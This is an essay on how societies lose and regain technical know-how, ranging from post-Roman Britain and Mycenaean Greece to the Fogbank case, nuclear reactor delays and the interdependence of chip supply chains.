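Almost nobody in Britain lived in a town before the Roman conquest. Under Roman rule the share rose to between 10 and 20%, according to *Identification and measurement of intensive economic growth in a Roman imperial province*. In the second and third centuries the province smelted more than 2,200 tons of iron a year. Roman government ended in about 410, and town life collapsed within a couple of generations. Heritage Calling's *What happened after the end of Roman rule in Britain* (2024) attributes this to the loss of soldiers and officials as customers, and of the coins the state had paid them.

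In *A Return to Prehistory?*, Ward-Perkins reports that potters in Britain stopped using the wheel in the early fifth century and did not take it up again for almost 300 years. *The Fifth Century*, an archaeological study, reports that by about 420 they had given up even the slow wheel, a simple turntable. These dates may be a little early, because Lyne (2016) argues in *The End of Roman Pottery Production in Southern Britain* that people in the south-east may have gone on using coins and Roman-style pots into the second quarter of the century.

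The potter's wheel is not hard to understand or build, so its loss, like the loss of bone points in Tasmania, fits Henrich's model poorly. Ward-Perkins thinks there were too few customers left to support specialist potters, though he admits that this is "hard to credit". A household that needs a few pots a year can shape them by hand and has little reason to spend months learning to use a wheel. Once the last trained potters had died, nobody nearby would have been able to teach the skill, even if customers had returned.

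The historian Robin Fleming argues, in a book summarized in Boston College's *School Notes* (2021), that people in lowland Britain also largely lost the skills of smelting iron and copper, making planks, quarrying stone, tanning and horticulture. Many of the fruits, vegetables and herbs that the Romans had introduced disappeared too, some for a thousand years, because they couldn't survive without gardeners.

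Salvage partly made up for this. Most villages could no longer smelt ore but still had smithies, where people reforged Roman scrap, according to a Harvard Gazette report of a lecture by Fleming. Scrap was plentiful because Roman builders had used iron for clamps, hinges, window grilles and giant nails. It kept villages supplied with tools, but it probably also removed much of the reason to keep smelting.

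Fine craftsmanship survived where rich people paid for it. The grave of an East Anglian ruler at Sutton Hoo, from the early seventh century, contained superb gold and garnet jewellery made in Britain. It also contained a rather rough pottery bottle, which was made on a wheel and so must have come from abroad. In Roman times a peasant could have owned a bottle like it, but Ward-Perkins thinks this one was almost certainly a luxury.

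Ward-Perkins argues that Britain's economy fell below its pre-Roman level. In the late Iron Age, southern Britain had regional potteries, silver coins and coastal settlements that lived partly by trade. It took three centuries to regain all of these, until about 700, when Ipswich had a large wheel-made pottery industry and traders were bringing in pots from the Continent. The potter's wheel probably returned through contact with the Continent, since potters in the Rhineland had never stopped using it.

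Some places did much better. *Aldborough and the metals economy of northern England, c. AD 345–1700* (Loveluck, Millett and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of metals in a six-metre core of river sediment from beside a Roman town in Yorkshire. Iron pollution dipped only slightly in the early to mid fifth century and then rose until the middle of the sixth. It fell sharply after that, perhaps because of plague, but recovered in the early seventh century. By about 900 it was more than double its level in the later Middle Ages.

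The dates before 1100 are rough, so these changes could have happened some decades earlier or later. Still, the core makes it hard to believe that all of Britain forgot how to smelt. Loveluck and colleagues suggest that "islands" of metalworkers survived. If so, people elsewhere in Britain could have relearned smelting without help from abroad.

### Lead in the Greenland ice

Much Roman silver came from lead ore. Smelting the ore put lead into the air, and a little of it fell with the snow on Greenland, where scientists can count the yearly layers of ice. *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice indicates European emissions tracked plagues, wars* (McConnell, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) reports more than 21,000 measurements from one ice core, dated to within a year or two. An earlier study that historians had relied on had only 18 samples for all of antiquity.

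Lead emissions were nearly four times as high in the first two centuries of the Roman Empire as in the last decades of the Republic. They plunged when the Antonine plague, probably smallpox, arrived in 165, and fell further in the third century. The first major recovery came in about 750, when miners were working again at Melle in France and in Derbyshire. Lead pollution did not return to early Roman levels until about 1200, roughly a thousand years after the plague, according to *Rise and spread of lead-silver metallurgy deciphered from peatland archives* (Delile, Dendievel and colleagues, 2026).

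This doesn't mean that Europeans lacked the necessary skills for a thousand years. The fall began almost 250 years before Roman rule ended in Britain, when North African potters were still exporting tableware in bulk. From the late third century to the middle of the fourth, the Romans made most of their coins from gold and copper alloy, so they needed less new silver. People can also melt down old metal instead of mining more, which *High variability between regional histories of long-term atmospheric Pb pollution* offers as one explanation for low lead levels in the Bronze Age.

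The ice record also depends on where the mines were. McConnell and colleagues estimate that smoke from the mines just east of the Rhine affected the ice up to five times as much as the same amount of smoke from southern Spain. When the Romans abandoned the mines east of the Rhine in AD 9, emissions in the record dropped, although no one had forgotten how to mine.

Delile and colleagues used the chemistry of lead in peat bogs to trace it to the mines it came from. Early medieval miners opened few new districts and worked mostly in those the Romans had mined. Either people remembered where the ore was, or the old workings were easy to find.

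### How Greece lost writing and got it back

In the thirteenth century BC, large palaces governed much of southern Greece. Their clerks kept accounts on clay tablets in Linear B, a script with about 90 signs for syllables and more than 100 for goods such as wine and chariots. Around 1200 BC most of the palaces burned, for reasons archaeologists still argue about. After that, people in Greece seem to have written nothing for about 400 years.

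Mycenaean Greece lost writing easily because so few people could write. Nearly all known Linear B texts are administrative records, and scholars have identified the handwriting of only a few dozen clerks at Pylos, one of the best-documented palaces. Once the palaces were gone, nobody had a reason to train new clerks. The fires that destroyed the palaces baked thousands of tablets hard enough to last, but nobody could read them until Michael Ventris deciphered the script in 1952.

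Greeks lost much less of their other know-how. They went on farming, working bronze and making pots on the wheel, and they learned to make iron tools in the same centuries. By about 950 BC, people at Lefkandi, on the island of Euboea, had put up a building almost 50 metres long and were burying goods from the Near East with their dead. Greek speakers on Cyprus also went on writing, in their own syllabic script.

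In about 800 BC, Greeks learned the alphabet from the Phoenicians, a trading people from what is now Lebanon. They used some of its consonant letters for vowels, which gave them a better script than Linear B, the one they had lost. Linear B clerks had to spell Knossos as "ko-no-so", while the new alphabet could spell almost any Greek word with a couple of dozen letters. Within a century people were scratching verses on cups, which nobody seems to have done in Linear B.

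The Phoenicians prospered in the meantime. In McConnell and colleagues' record, lead emissions start to rise in about 1000 BC, as the Phoenicians spread into the western Mediterranean. The 400-year gap therefore measures how long it took for literate neighbours to become regular trading partners, not how long an isolated people would need to reinvent writing.

### Losing people or buildings but keeping the skills

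The Black Death of 1347–51 killed at least a third of Europe's population, which did not recover until about 1500, according to *Recovery from multi‐millennial natural coastal hypoxia in the Stockholm Archipelago, Baltic Sea*. In Henrich's equation, losing a third of the learners lowers a skill's improvement per generation by about 0.4β, and losing half by about 0.7β. Only skills that people were barely sustaining would start to decay.

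Europe seems to have lost no important technique after the Black Death. Loveluck and colleagues report that iron pollution at Aldborough fell sharply in about 1351, but that Yorkshire's lead output was growing again by the 1370s. Lead output across Europe recovered later, in the mid-fifteenth century, according to Delile and colleagues. Johannes Gutenberg developed his printing press in about 1450, when Europe still had fewer people than a century earlier.

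The survivors also inherited the land, tools and buildings of the dead. Luisa Rodriguez, in a study of recovery from collapse drafted in 2019 and 2020, cites estimates that they had up to twice the resources per person. Towns, trade and governments survived too, so the remaining smiths still had customers, and a village that had lost its smith could find another in the next town.

Lead emissions stayed low for more than 500 years after the Antonine plague. McConnell and colleagues contrast this with the Black Death and conclude that Roman society was less resilient. But the Romans also changed what they made their coins from, which may explain the difference as much as resilience does.

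The Second World War killed many people in Germany and Japan and destroyed much of their housing, transport and industry. In 1946, industrial output in Japan and in what became West Germany was about a third of its mid-1930s level. Both countries had passed their mid-1930s level by the early 1950s. In 2002 the economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein found that most bombed Japanese cities had regained their old rank by size within about 15 years.

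Economic historians estimate that western Germany ended the war with more industrial equipment than it had in 1936, because wartime investment outweighed the damage. Its output was low largely because railways were broken, coal was short and the currency was almost worthless. Both countries also got American aid and could buy what they lacked from abroad. Their recovery shows that skilled people can repair a damaged industrial economy within a few years, but they did not have to rebuild one from nothing.

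These societies kept their techniques despite heavy death tolls or widespread destruction. Greek clerks and British potters, whose skills died out, had gone without employers or customers for longer than a working lifetime. This can't be the whole explanation, because fifth-century Britain lost its government, towns and trade at about the same time, and nobody can say which loss did the most harm. But it suggests that a skill is most at risk in the generation or so after a collapse, when the people who have it are still alive but have no work.

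### How long downturns last, and how long growth took

Famous collapses may not be typical, so some researchers have compared many cases. In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) gathered radiocarbon dates from 16 regions, covering 30,000 years in all. A region probably had more people in the centuries that left more dated remains. The researchers fitted a curve of steady growth to each region and counted a downturn whenever the number of dated remains fell clearly below it. They found 154 downturns, with a median length of 98 years. The number fell by more than half in only a third of them, but 29 lasted more than 500 years.

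Riris and colleagues treated a downturn as over when activity returned to the expected range. In 86% of cases, activity was still lower at that point than when the downturn began, so a downturn's length is not quite a recovery time. Radiocarbon dates also cannot show whether people kept their techniques, so a region that lost writing but kept its farmers would show little downturn.

Riris and colleagues' main finding is that populations with more frequent downturns withstood them better and recovered more fully. If that is right, a civilisation that has never been through a global collapse might cope badly with its first. But they calculated frequency by dividing the number of downturns a region had experienced so far by the length of the current one. A region's third downturn therefore has a frequency ten times higher if it lasts 50 years than if it lasts 500. Short downturns are probably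 also shallower, so this measure may have produced part of the correlation.

In *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution* (2022), Wand and Hoyer studied how long societies took to first become complex. They used Seshat, a databank that scores past societies on features such as population, layers of government, writing and money. Seshat gives a score for each century in fixed regions, each roughly 100 kilometres across (*Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change*, 2026). They lined up 23 regions by the date when each first passed a threshold of complexity, then fitted a single S-shaped curve to all of them.

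The steep rise in complexity lasted about 2,500 years, or about 4,000 if its start and end are defined more loosely. Every region had crises in which complexity fell sharply before recovering, and none completed the rise under one continuous set of institutions. In most regions, conquest or outside influence accounted for part of the rise. Only four, including Upper Egypt and the Yellow River valley, had a continuous culture for about as long as the rise usually took.

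Wand and Hoyer included only the 23 of the databank's 35 regions that reached the threshold. The 12 they left out, including all those in Australia and Oceania, had only about six centuries of data on average, compared with almost six millennia for the others, so some might have reached it with more time. Even so, leaving them out makes growth look more dependable than it was.

The 2,500-year figure, which some writers use to estimate how long recovery would take, describes people who, at least in the earliest centres, had no complete example of a state, a script or a currency to copy. The scores also stop before modern industry, so they can't show how long rebuilding it would take.

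### One industrial revolution

Rodriguez contrasts farming with industry. People in several parts of the world took up farming independently after the last ice age, so people would probably do so again if they lost it and the climate was suitable. Industrialisation started only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, and other countries copied it.

Some historians think the Industrial Revolution nearly started in the Roman Empire, which had a growing population, long-distance trade, property rights and rising demand for consumer goods, and burned some coal. *Identification and measurement of intensive economic growth in a Roman imperial province* adds evidence that output per person, not just population, rose in Roman Britain.

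The economic historian Eric Jones makes a similar case for China under the Northern Song dynasty, from 960 to 1127. The Chinese had movable type, blast furnaces, magnetic compasses and water-powered textile machines. Their ships had watertight compartments and could carry several hundred tons, and their farm output grew faster than the population. Growth later stalled, and invaders conquered first the north and then the rest of China. On this view, Song China might have industrialised some 700 years before Britain if it had been luckier in war.

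Rodriguez describes three schools of thought about what was needed:

- Markets: A growing population with money to spend is enough. Rome and Song China both had one, so they were unlucky not to industrialise.
- Resources: Industry also needs abundant raw materials, which only societies such as colonial empires could obtain.
- Institutions and culture: Industry needs markets, resources and a society that rewards invention. Britain had high wages and cheap coal, which made labour-saving machines worth building, and it had educated inventors who had taken up the scientific method.

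The third view makes Britain's success look the most accidental. Its high wages, for instance, may have resulted partly from the Black Death. But industry doesn't necessarily require everything on the long list of things that Britain had. Historians can find something special about any country that does something first, and they have no second, independent case to check the list against.

Industrialisation began independently only once, in Britain, but that doesn't show it is unlikely. By the eighteenth century, ships carried people, books and machines between continents, so other countries copied British factories long before they could have invented their own.

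One case is weak evidence of how long industrialisation usually takes. As a rough calculation, suppose that the right conditions for it arise at random in farming societies, at a constant average rate, and that they first arose after 10,000 years. The standard 95% confidence interval for the average wait then runs from about 2,700 years to almost 400,000. The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. If technology accumulates, industrialisation should have been far more likely in 1700 than in 5000 BC, and survivors who kept much of the knowledge of 1700 would not be starting from the beginning.

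Imitation has been much faster than invention. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in about 50 years. But China could buy machines and learn from countries that already had working factories.

### Neighbours and farmers

Most of the societies that recovered, including modern China, had help from societies that had not collapsed. Anglo-Saxon potters could learn from the Continent and Greeks from the Phoenicians, and the United States helped West Germany and Japan. When the western Roman Empire broke up, the eastern half survived, and its capital, Constantinople, held out until 1453. No past collapse affected the whole world at once, so none shows how long recovery takes without outside help. But a worldwide catastrophe would probably damage some places less than others, and the least damaged regions might help the rest recover.

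Earlier societies could also feed themselves more easily after a collapse than modern ones could. At least 80% of people in Roman Britain lived outside the towns, and most of them could go on growing food when the towns failed. In rich countries today only a few per cent of workers farm, and they depend on fuel, fertiliser and spare parts from elsewhere. Many survivors of a modern collapse would have to learn to farm before they could do much else, and they would have much less time to learn than the Anglo-Saxons took to relearn the potter's wheel.

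## Modern attempts to recreate lost or undocumented techniques

Modern engineers who try to copy or revive a technique usually have articles, drawings or reports to work from, whereas Anglo-Saxon potters had no manual for the wheel. The modern attempts are therefore a better guide to how much know-how survives in writing.

### Copying a laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at a higher pressure than anyone else had managed. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how the technique reached seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to.

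Nobody Harry Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with them. Two attempts that relied on talking to someone who knew all the details but had never built one both failed.

In an interview with Physics Today, Collins gave an example of what a circuit diagram leaves out. The laser needs a big, heavy capacitor connected to its top electrode. Someone with only the diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, but the longer wire would stop the laser from working. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

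Some of the knowledge missing from the articles could have been written down and was not tacit. Scientists were competing, and some published enough to show that they had built the laser but not enough for a rival to copy it. The builders also didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory believed its electrodes had to follow a precise mathematical curve, and couldn't make them. Another had filed the shapes roughly from templates and a third had used aluminium banister rail, and both succeeded. Collins estimates that sharing the news that these rougher shapes worked would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

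The laser case may understate how useful writing can be, because people who write manuals for survivors would have no reason to hold anything back. One later article did include scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American university set out to build a laser from it, but began by phoning the authors to check the measurements. Collins also concedes that the case probably suits his argument unusually well, because the field was new and scientists hadn't learned the relevant skills in training.

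A later case took much longer. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that Western physicists took about 20 years to match measurements made in Moscow of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating once set going. Part of the skill was in hanging the crystal so that it lost very little energy. The Russians used Chinese silk thread greased with pig fat, but they couldn't fully describe how. A Glasgow group succeeded only after visiting Moscow and hosting one of the Russians in Glasgow. The difficulty of the technique may not explain the whole delay, because few laboratories needed the measurement and people are slow to spend years repeating a result they don't quite trust.

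### Weapons skill and Fogbank

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if weapons design stopped and the designers died without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense be "uninvented". Building them again would be more like reinventing them than copying them.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's main historical evidence is that copying the atomic bomb was slow. Soviet designers had a detailed description of the American bomb from a spy, but they took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain's project also took longer than the American one, although several British scientists had worked on the American one. These figures come from *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article about MacKenzie and Spinardi's research.

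But both countries also had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material, which took a massive effort in a Soviet Union devastated by war, so the four years can't show how long it took to relearn the skills. Both copies eventually worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device fairly quickly, so the argument applies best to advanced designs. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, along with its materials and institutions.

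The United States unintentionally tested the argument with Fogbank, a classified material in some of its nuclear warheads. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed more Fogbank to refurbish a type called the W76. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, the agency had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew how had left or retired. The agency had also dismantled the factory, except for a small pilot plant.

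It built a new factory, which opened about a year late, and in March 2007 it found problems with the final batches. The first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year behind schedule. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million, about 2% of the programme's estimated cost of $3.1 billion. Only $22 million went on solving the production problems. Another $23 million went on developing a substitute, and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant and its technicians ready while they waited.

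GAO blamed the agency's poor management as well as lost knowledge. The agency had planned to practise making Fogbank in the pilot plant but stopped in 2003, when it moved the money to other programmes. It had also dropped the idea of a substitute in 2000 because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, although its own review of an earlier warhead had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

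The agency denied having forgotten anything. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it blamed the normal difficulty of starting a new production line, though it admitted that retirements had made this harder. It also said that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. In both accounts the agency recovered, though they differ on how much it had lost. The agency finished the whole programme under budget and ahead of schedule, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE AND NNSA Celebrate W76-1 Life Extension Program* (2019).

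The agency couldn't produce a substitute for one of the materials in another weapon, the B61 bomb. It managed without one partly because it could reuse material from bombs the military no longer wanted.

### How quickly a factory forgets

Economists have measured forgetting more directly in aircraft factories. Workers normally need fewer hours per plane as they build more. In 2000, C. Lanier Benkard studied Lockheed's records for the L-1011 TriStar, an airliner whose output fell from about 40 a year in 1974 to fewer than ten in 1978. The hours per plane fell at first, then rose as production slowed. Benkard found this pattern consistent with the company losing about 39% of its accumulated experience each year and replacing some of it by building new planes. Layoffs probably caused much of this loss, because union rules moved many of the remaining workers into unfamiliar jobs.

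If Lockheed stopped building planes, a loss of 39% a year would leave about 8% of the experience after five years and less than 1% after ten. Benkard measured how efficiently Lockheed could build the plane, not whether it could build it. At worst, the company would be back where it was with its first TriStar, which flew but took far more work to build than later ones.

The Minneapolis Fed describes research that seems to contradict Benkard. Economists studied strikes at the factories that made the TriStar and another airliner, the MD-80. Costs rose slightly around the time of each strike but soon returned to normal. The researchers note that supervisors and managers filled in for the strikers, which limits how much know-how a company loses.

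However, Benkard's estimate also implies that the hours needed per plane rise only slightly after a short stoppage. As a rule of thumb, doubling the number of planes built cuts the hours per plane by about 20%. On that assumption, losing experience at Benkard's rate for three months would add about 4% to the hours. The strikes therefore don't refute his estimate, but they suggest that keeping the supervisors matters a great deal.

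### Reactors after a long gap

Several rich countries stopped building nuclear power stations for decades and then started again. The table shows how late their first new reactors were, with two in China for comparison. The gap starts when the country last began building a reactor that it later finished.

| Reactors | Gap before construction began | First due | Running, or now expected | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
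| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | 30 years | 2009 | 2023 | 14 years |
| Flamanville 3, France | 17 years | 2012 | 2024 | 12 years |
| Vogtle 3 and 4, United States | 35 years | 2016–17 | 2023–24 | 7 years |
| Hinkley Point C, first reactor, Britain | 30 years | 2025 | 2030 | 5 years |
| Taishan 1 and 2, China | None | 2013–14 | 2018–19 | 5 years |

Costs rose too. Vogtle's went from about $14 billion to more than $35 billion. EDF (2026), the French company building Hinkley Point C, expects it to cost £35 billion in 2015 prices. That is about twice the original estimate of £18 billion, according to Building's *First British nuclear reactor for generation won't be operational until 2030*. Utilities in South Carolina spent about $9 billion on two reactors like Vogtle's and abandoned them in 2017.

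Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker Peugeot, reviewed the Flamanville project in 2019 and blamed its problems on a general loss of skills, including welding, as well as bad management and unrealistic initial estimates.

But France had the shortest gap of the four Western countries and the second-longest delay. If forgetting were the main cause, longer gaps should mean longer delays, at least until nobody with experience is left. China was building reactors all the time, yet the two at Taishan were still five years late. They share a design with the three European projects, and their builders were among the first to attempt it. Steady practice doesn't guarantee falling costs either. In 2010 the researcher Arnulf Grubler found that French reactors had become more expensive during the decades when France was building them one after another.

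Britain is about to test how much recent practice helps in building a nuclear power station. Sizewell C's design will be 85% the same as Hinkley Point C's, according to *Sizewell C* (2026), a report by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. EDF lists a £1.6 billion payment to Hinkley Point C for its expertise and the benefits of repeating its design. Even so, the committee reports an expected cost of between £40.5 billion and £47.7 billion. Hinkley's cost of £35 billion in 2015 prices is well above £45 billion in today's money, so the second plant might save several billion pounds or nothing. The committee adds that nobody has built a comparable nuclear power station on time and on budget.

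The completed reactors work, so these countries kept the ability to build them, though doing so was expensive. A society with little to spare might not be able to afford it. It could spend much of its surplus on reactors and, like the utilities in South Carolina, get no electricity from them.

### Copying from a working example

In 1944 three American B-29 bombers landed intact in the Soviet Far East, and the Soviet Union kept them. In 1945 Stalin ordered engineers to copy the plane. They took one apart, used another for test flights and kept the third for reference. The copy, the Tupolev Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, about two years after the order. Boeing had taken more than two and a half years from the US Army's request to the first flight of the original.

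In the same decade, the same government copied a bomber from real examples faster than the Americans had developed it, but took longer than the Americans to build an atomic bomb, which it copied from a description. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the atomic bomb needed a new industry to supply its material, but it fits the laser case. An engineer who can look at a working machine can check details that nobody thought to write down, such as where the capacitor goes.

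The Soviet engineers' biggest task was working out how to make the bomber's materials, for which they had no instructions. Their factories rolled aluminium sheet in metric thicknesses, so they had to recalculate the strength and weight of many parts. Hundreds of factories and institutes contributed. The engineers had a head start with the engine because they had been building and developing American engines of the same family under licence since the 1930s. People who had never made an aero engine would have learned much less from taking one apart.

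Copying a working machine can also fail. Collins mentions a British group that built what it believed was an exact copy of a successful laser. The copy didn't work, nobody could tell why, and the group gave up.

Knowing that something is possible can help people build it, even if they have no example to copy. The Canadians who invented the TEA laser went ahead although others had assured them, in writing and in person, that the principle couldn't work. Anyone who read the announcement in 1970 knew that it could. Good laboratories could sometimes manage without this help. A British laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version, and Collins takes this as a sign that people might reinvent the laser without the literature.

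### A toaster and a microchip

Thomas Thwaites, the designer who tried to make a toaster from raw materials, had a working example and knew that toasters were possible. He also used modern equipment. When his chimney-pot furnace produced bad iron, he finished smelting it in a microwave oven, with the help of a patent for an industrial process. He collected water from an old copper mine in Wales and used an electric current to extract the copper.

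Thomas Thwaites, who tried to build a toaster from raw materials, resorted to melting down manufactured goods for two of his five materials, plastic and nickel. The oil company BP wouldn't give him any crude oil, and his potato-starch plastic failed, so he used plastic waste. He got his nickel from Canadian coins he had bought online. Survivors of a collapse would probably also melt down manufactured goods for as long as they could find them.

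Sam Zeloof, an American student, had more success with a much harder device. He began making integrated circuits in his parents' garage in New Jersey while still at school. In 2018 he completed a chip with six transistors, and by 2021 he had made one with about 100. The semiconductor industry took more than a decade to get from its first integrated circuit to the first commercial microprocessor, which had about 2,300 transistors and features similar in size to those on Zeloof's second chip. Zeloof learned largely from old technical papers and other people's online posts, which is good evidence that a determined beginner can learn a very difficult craft from written sources.

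Zeloof bought ready-made silicon wafers, chemicals and second-hand laboratory equipment, and converted an ordinary projector to print the circuit patterns. He made a working chip from some of the purest material that industry produces, while Thwaites, who started with ore, couldn't make a heating element that lasted more than a few seconds. How much a person can do with written instructions seems to depend a great deal on the materials and equipment they can buy.

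Everyone in these cases could buy things from working industries. The laser builders already had oscilloscopes, and when Fogbank production went wrong, the US government could call on its weapons laboratories and private companies. After a collapse, laser builders might first have to make the oscilloscope, the mirrors and the glass. The times and costs recorded here do not include that work.

In other ways these cases make recovery look harder than it might be. Thwaites worked mostly alone on a small budget, and the agency that needed Fogbank left its pilot plant idle to save money. The British laser laboratories mostly avoided one another, and didn't get in touch even when Collins deliberately passed news of useful progress between them. People who needed a furnace to get through the winter would presumably be more willing to ask others for help.

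## How today's industry depends on itself

The industries that supplied Sam Zeloof's silicon wafers and Thomas Thwaites's microwave oven depend on one another for machines, materials and power. Survivors who tried to restart one would soon need products from the others. Advanced computer chips probably depend on more industries than anything else people make.

### From quartz to an advanced chip

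A chip begins as silicon, which is abundant in sand and rock but always combined with oxygen. Manufacturers usually start with lumps of quartz. Roussilhe, Pirson and colleagues (2025), in *Purer than pure*, describe how they purify it:

1. Furnaces heat the quartz with carbon, which removes the oxygen and leaves silicon that is 98 to 99% pure.
2. Chemical plants turn this silicon into a gas and deposit it again as a solid called polysilicon, with about one part in a billion of impurities.
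3. Crystal growers melt the polysilicon and slowly pull a single large crystal out of it. Impurities are now down to about one part in 100 billion.
4. They saw the crystal into thin discs, called wafers.

A chip factory coats each wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, projects a pattern onto it and etches the pattern into the surface. It repeats similar steps for each layer, adding other materials. Some of the newest chips have more than 20 layers of metal wiring. According to *A systematic Approach to constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026), this process takes months, and one advanced factory costs more than $10 billion. Other workers then cut up the wafer, connect the chips to memory and test them.

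Electronics uses only about 1% of mined quartz, but it needs the silicon from that quartz in a form that only about 35 factories in the world can produce. Roussilhe and colleagues also estimate that chipmakers use more than 85% of the non-radioactive elements, many at purities that no other industry needs. Photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to pattern chips, come largely from Japanese firms such as JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

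Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compiled the market shares in this table.

| Step | Main suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | Three firms | 74% |
| Silicon wafers | Five firms | 90% |
| Chip factory equipment | Five firms | 70% |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Making the most advanced processors | Factories in Taiwan | 92% |
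| Fast memory for AI chips | Three firms | 100% |
| Advanced packaging for AI chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% |

The figure for Taiwan's share comes from a 2021 study, and the share has probably fallen because TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona. ASML still has no competitor. Its machines print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, which they produce by hitting drops of molten tin with a laser tens of thousands of times a second. Glass lenses would absorb this light, so the machines use extremely smooth mirrors, which ASML buys from a single company, Zeiss.

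Akimitsu argues that this concentration mostly results from where people built factories, not from where the minerals are. China produces about 99% of the world's raw gallium, a metal used in some chips. Other countries could also extract it from ordinary aluminium ore, but they would need time and a working chemical industry.

Akimitsu also explains why a cheap material can matter so much. If a material accounts for 0.1% of a chip's cost, a tenfold price rise makes the chip less than 1% more expensive, but the chip can't be made if nobody can get the material.

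### Industries that need their own products

Many industries depend on products they help to make. Most large power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any, so grid operators keep a few hydroelectric or diesel generators that can start without outside power. The grid also needs large transformers, which take 12 to 24 months to make in factories that run on grid power. Mines need diesel and steel, and making those requires oil wells, refineries and more mines. Machine tools, such as lathes, make the parts for new machine tools.

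At current prices, many chips depend on the mass production of steel, and modern steelworks in turn use chips to control their furnaces. The lasers in an older but still common kind of lithography machine use a gas that is mostly neon. Neon makes up a tiny fraction of the air, and Roussilhe and colleagues report that extracting it is profitable only at plants that also separate at least 800 tons of oxygen a day. The largest such plants generally supply steelworks. Chipmaking needn't always depend on steel in this way, because the newest lithography machines use hydrogen instead of neon.

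All these industries began without the products they now need. People dug the first coal by hand. Nineteenth-century engineers needed accurately flat metal plates to build precise machines, and they made them without a flat plate to copy. They compared three plates in pairs and scraped off the high spots. They needed three because a slightly domed plate can fit a slightly hollow one perfectly, but three plates can all fit each other only if they are flat.

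A restart is therefore easier where people know a cruder way to begin. Survivors could make iron with charcoal and use it to build better furnaces. Advanced chips have no comparably simple starting point, because engineers design them on computers and make them with machines that also contain chips. Survivors would probably have to start with simple circuits like Zeloof's and gradually develop more complex ones.

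### Closure and the missing few per cent

In 1980 a NASA summer study designed a factory that would land on the Moon and build copies of itself. Its report, *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), discusses closure, or how much of itself a system can make. For complete closure, the factory must process all the matter it needs, generate enough energy and control every operation. It must also make enough of each part, fast enough.

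Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had put achievable closure at 90 to 96%. Engineers called the rest "vitamin parts", because the system needs only small amounts of them but can't do without them. They included electronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light enough to send from Earth.

Survivors might have nobody to send them vitamin parts. Suppose a town has 100 lathes of evenly spread ages, and each lasts ten years, so the town needs ten new ones a year. It can make 96% of each lathe by weight, but not the bearings, and it has 50 spare sets of those. For five years it builds ten lathes a year and still has 100. Then it can build none, and ten years later the last lathe wears out. The town could delay this by reusing bearings or fitting plain bronze ones, which are easier to make but less suitable for some work.

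The town could also learn to make bearings, but it would then need hard steel, grinding wheels and a precise grinder, and the grinder might need parts that the town can't make either. The NASA study points out that if making each part requires, on average, at least one new kind of part, the list of parts never ends. If the average is below one, the list ends but may still be long. A machine with 1,000 kinds of part would need about 2,000 kinds in all if the average were 0.5, and about 100,000 if it were 0.99.

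Reaching complete closure can also take far more raw material. The study calculated that a lunar factory could reach 90% closure by processing between 2 and 14 kilograms of Moon soil for each kilogram of product. Complete closure would take 45 kilograms for a design that used 18 elements, but 2,984 kilograms for one that used 84 elements in the proportions of American industry. Survivors on Earth would have ores and scrap much richer than Moon soil, but they too would find it easier to supply an industry that used fewer elements.

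The world economy makes every kind of machine it uses, so complete closure is possible at that scale. According to the NASA study, the size of the smallest self-sufficient "machine economy" is unknown.

### Counting what a product needs

In 2009, the physicist César Hidalgo and the economist Ricardo Hausmann used export data to try to estimate how much know-how different economies have. They counted how many products each country exported and how many countries exported each product. A product that few countries export may need many capabilities, or it may just be rare, like diamonds. So they also checked whether the countries that export it have many other exports. They used the answers to revise the scores of both countries and products, then repeated the process.

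In a later book, they and their colleagues compared Singapore with Pakistan, which exported a similar number of products. Far fewer countries exported what Singapore did, and those countries tended to export many other products too. By this measure, Singapore's economy is much more complex. But Singapore imports most of its food and raw materials, so a country can score highly on complexity and still have low closure.

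Another approach is to trace the history of inventions. The Historical Tech Tree, a website that the writer Étienne Fortier-Dubois launched in 2025, covers more than a thousand inventions, starting with stone tools, and links them to the earlier ones they built on or improved. The links from a chip lead back through the transistor and photography to glass and metalworking. As in Arthur and Polak's simulation, the later inventions mostly use earlier ones.

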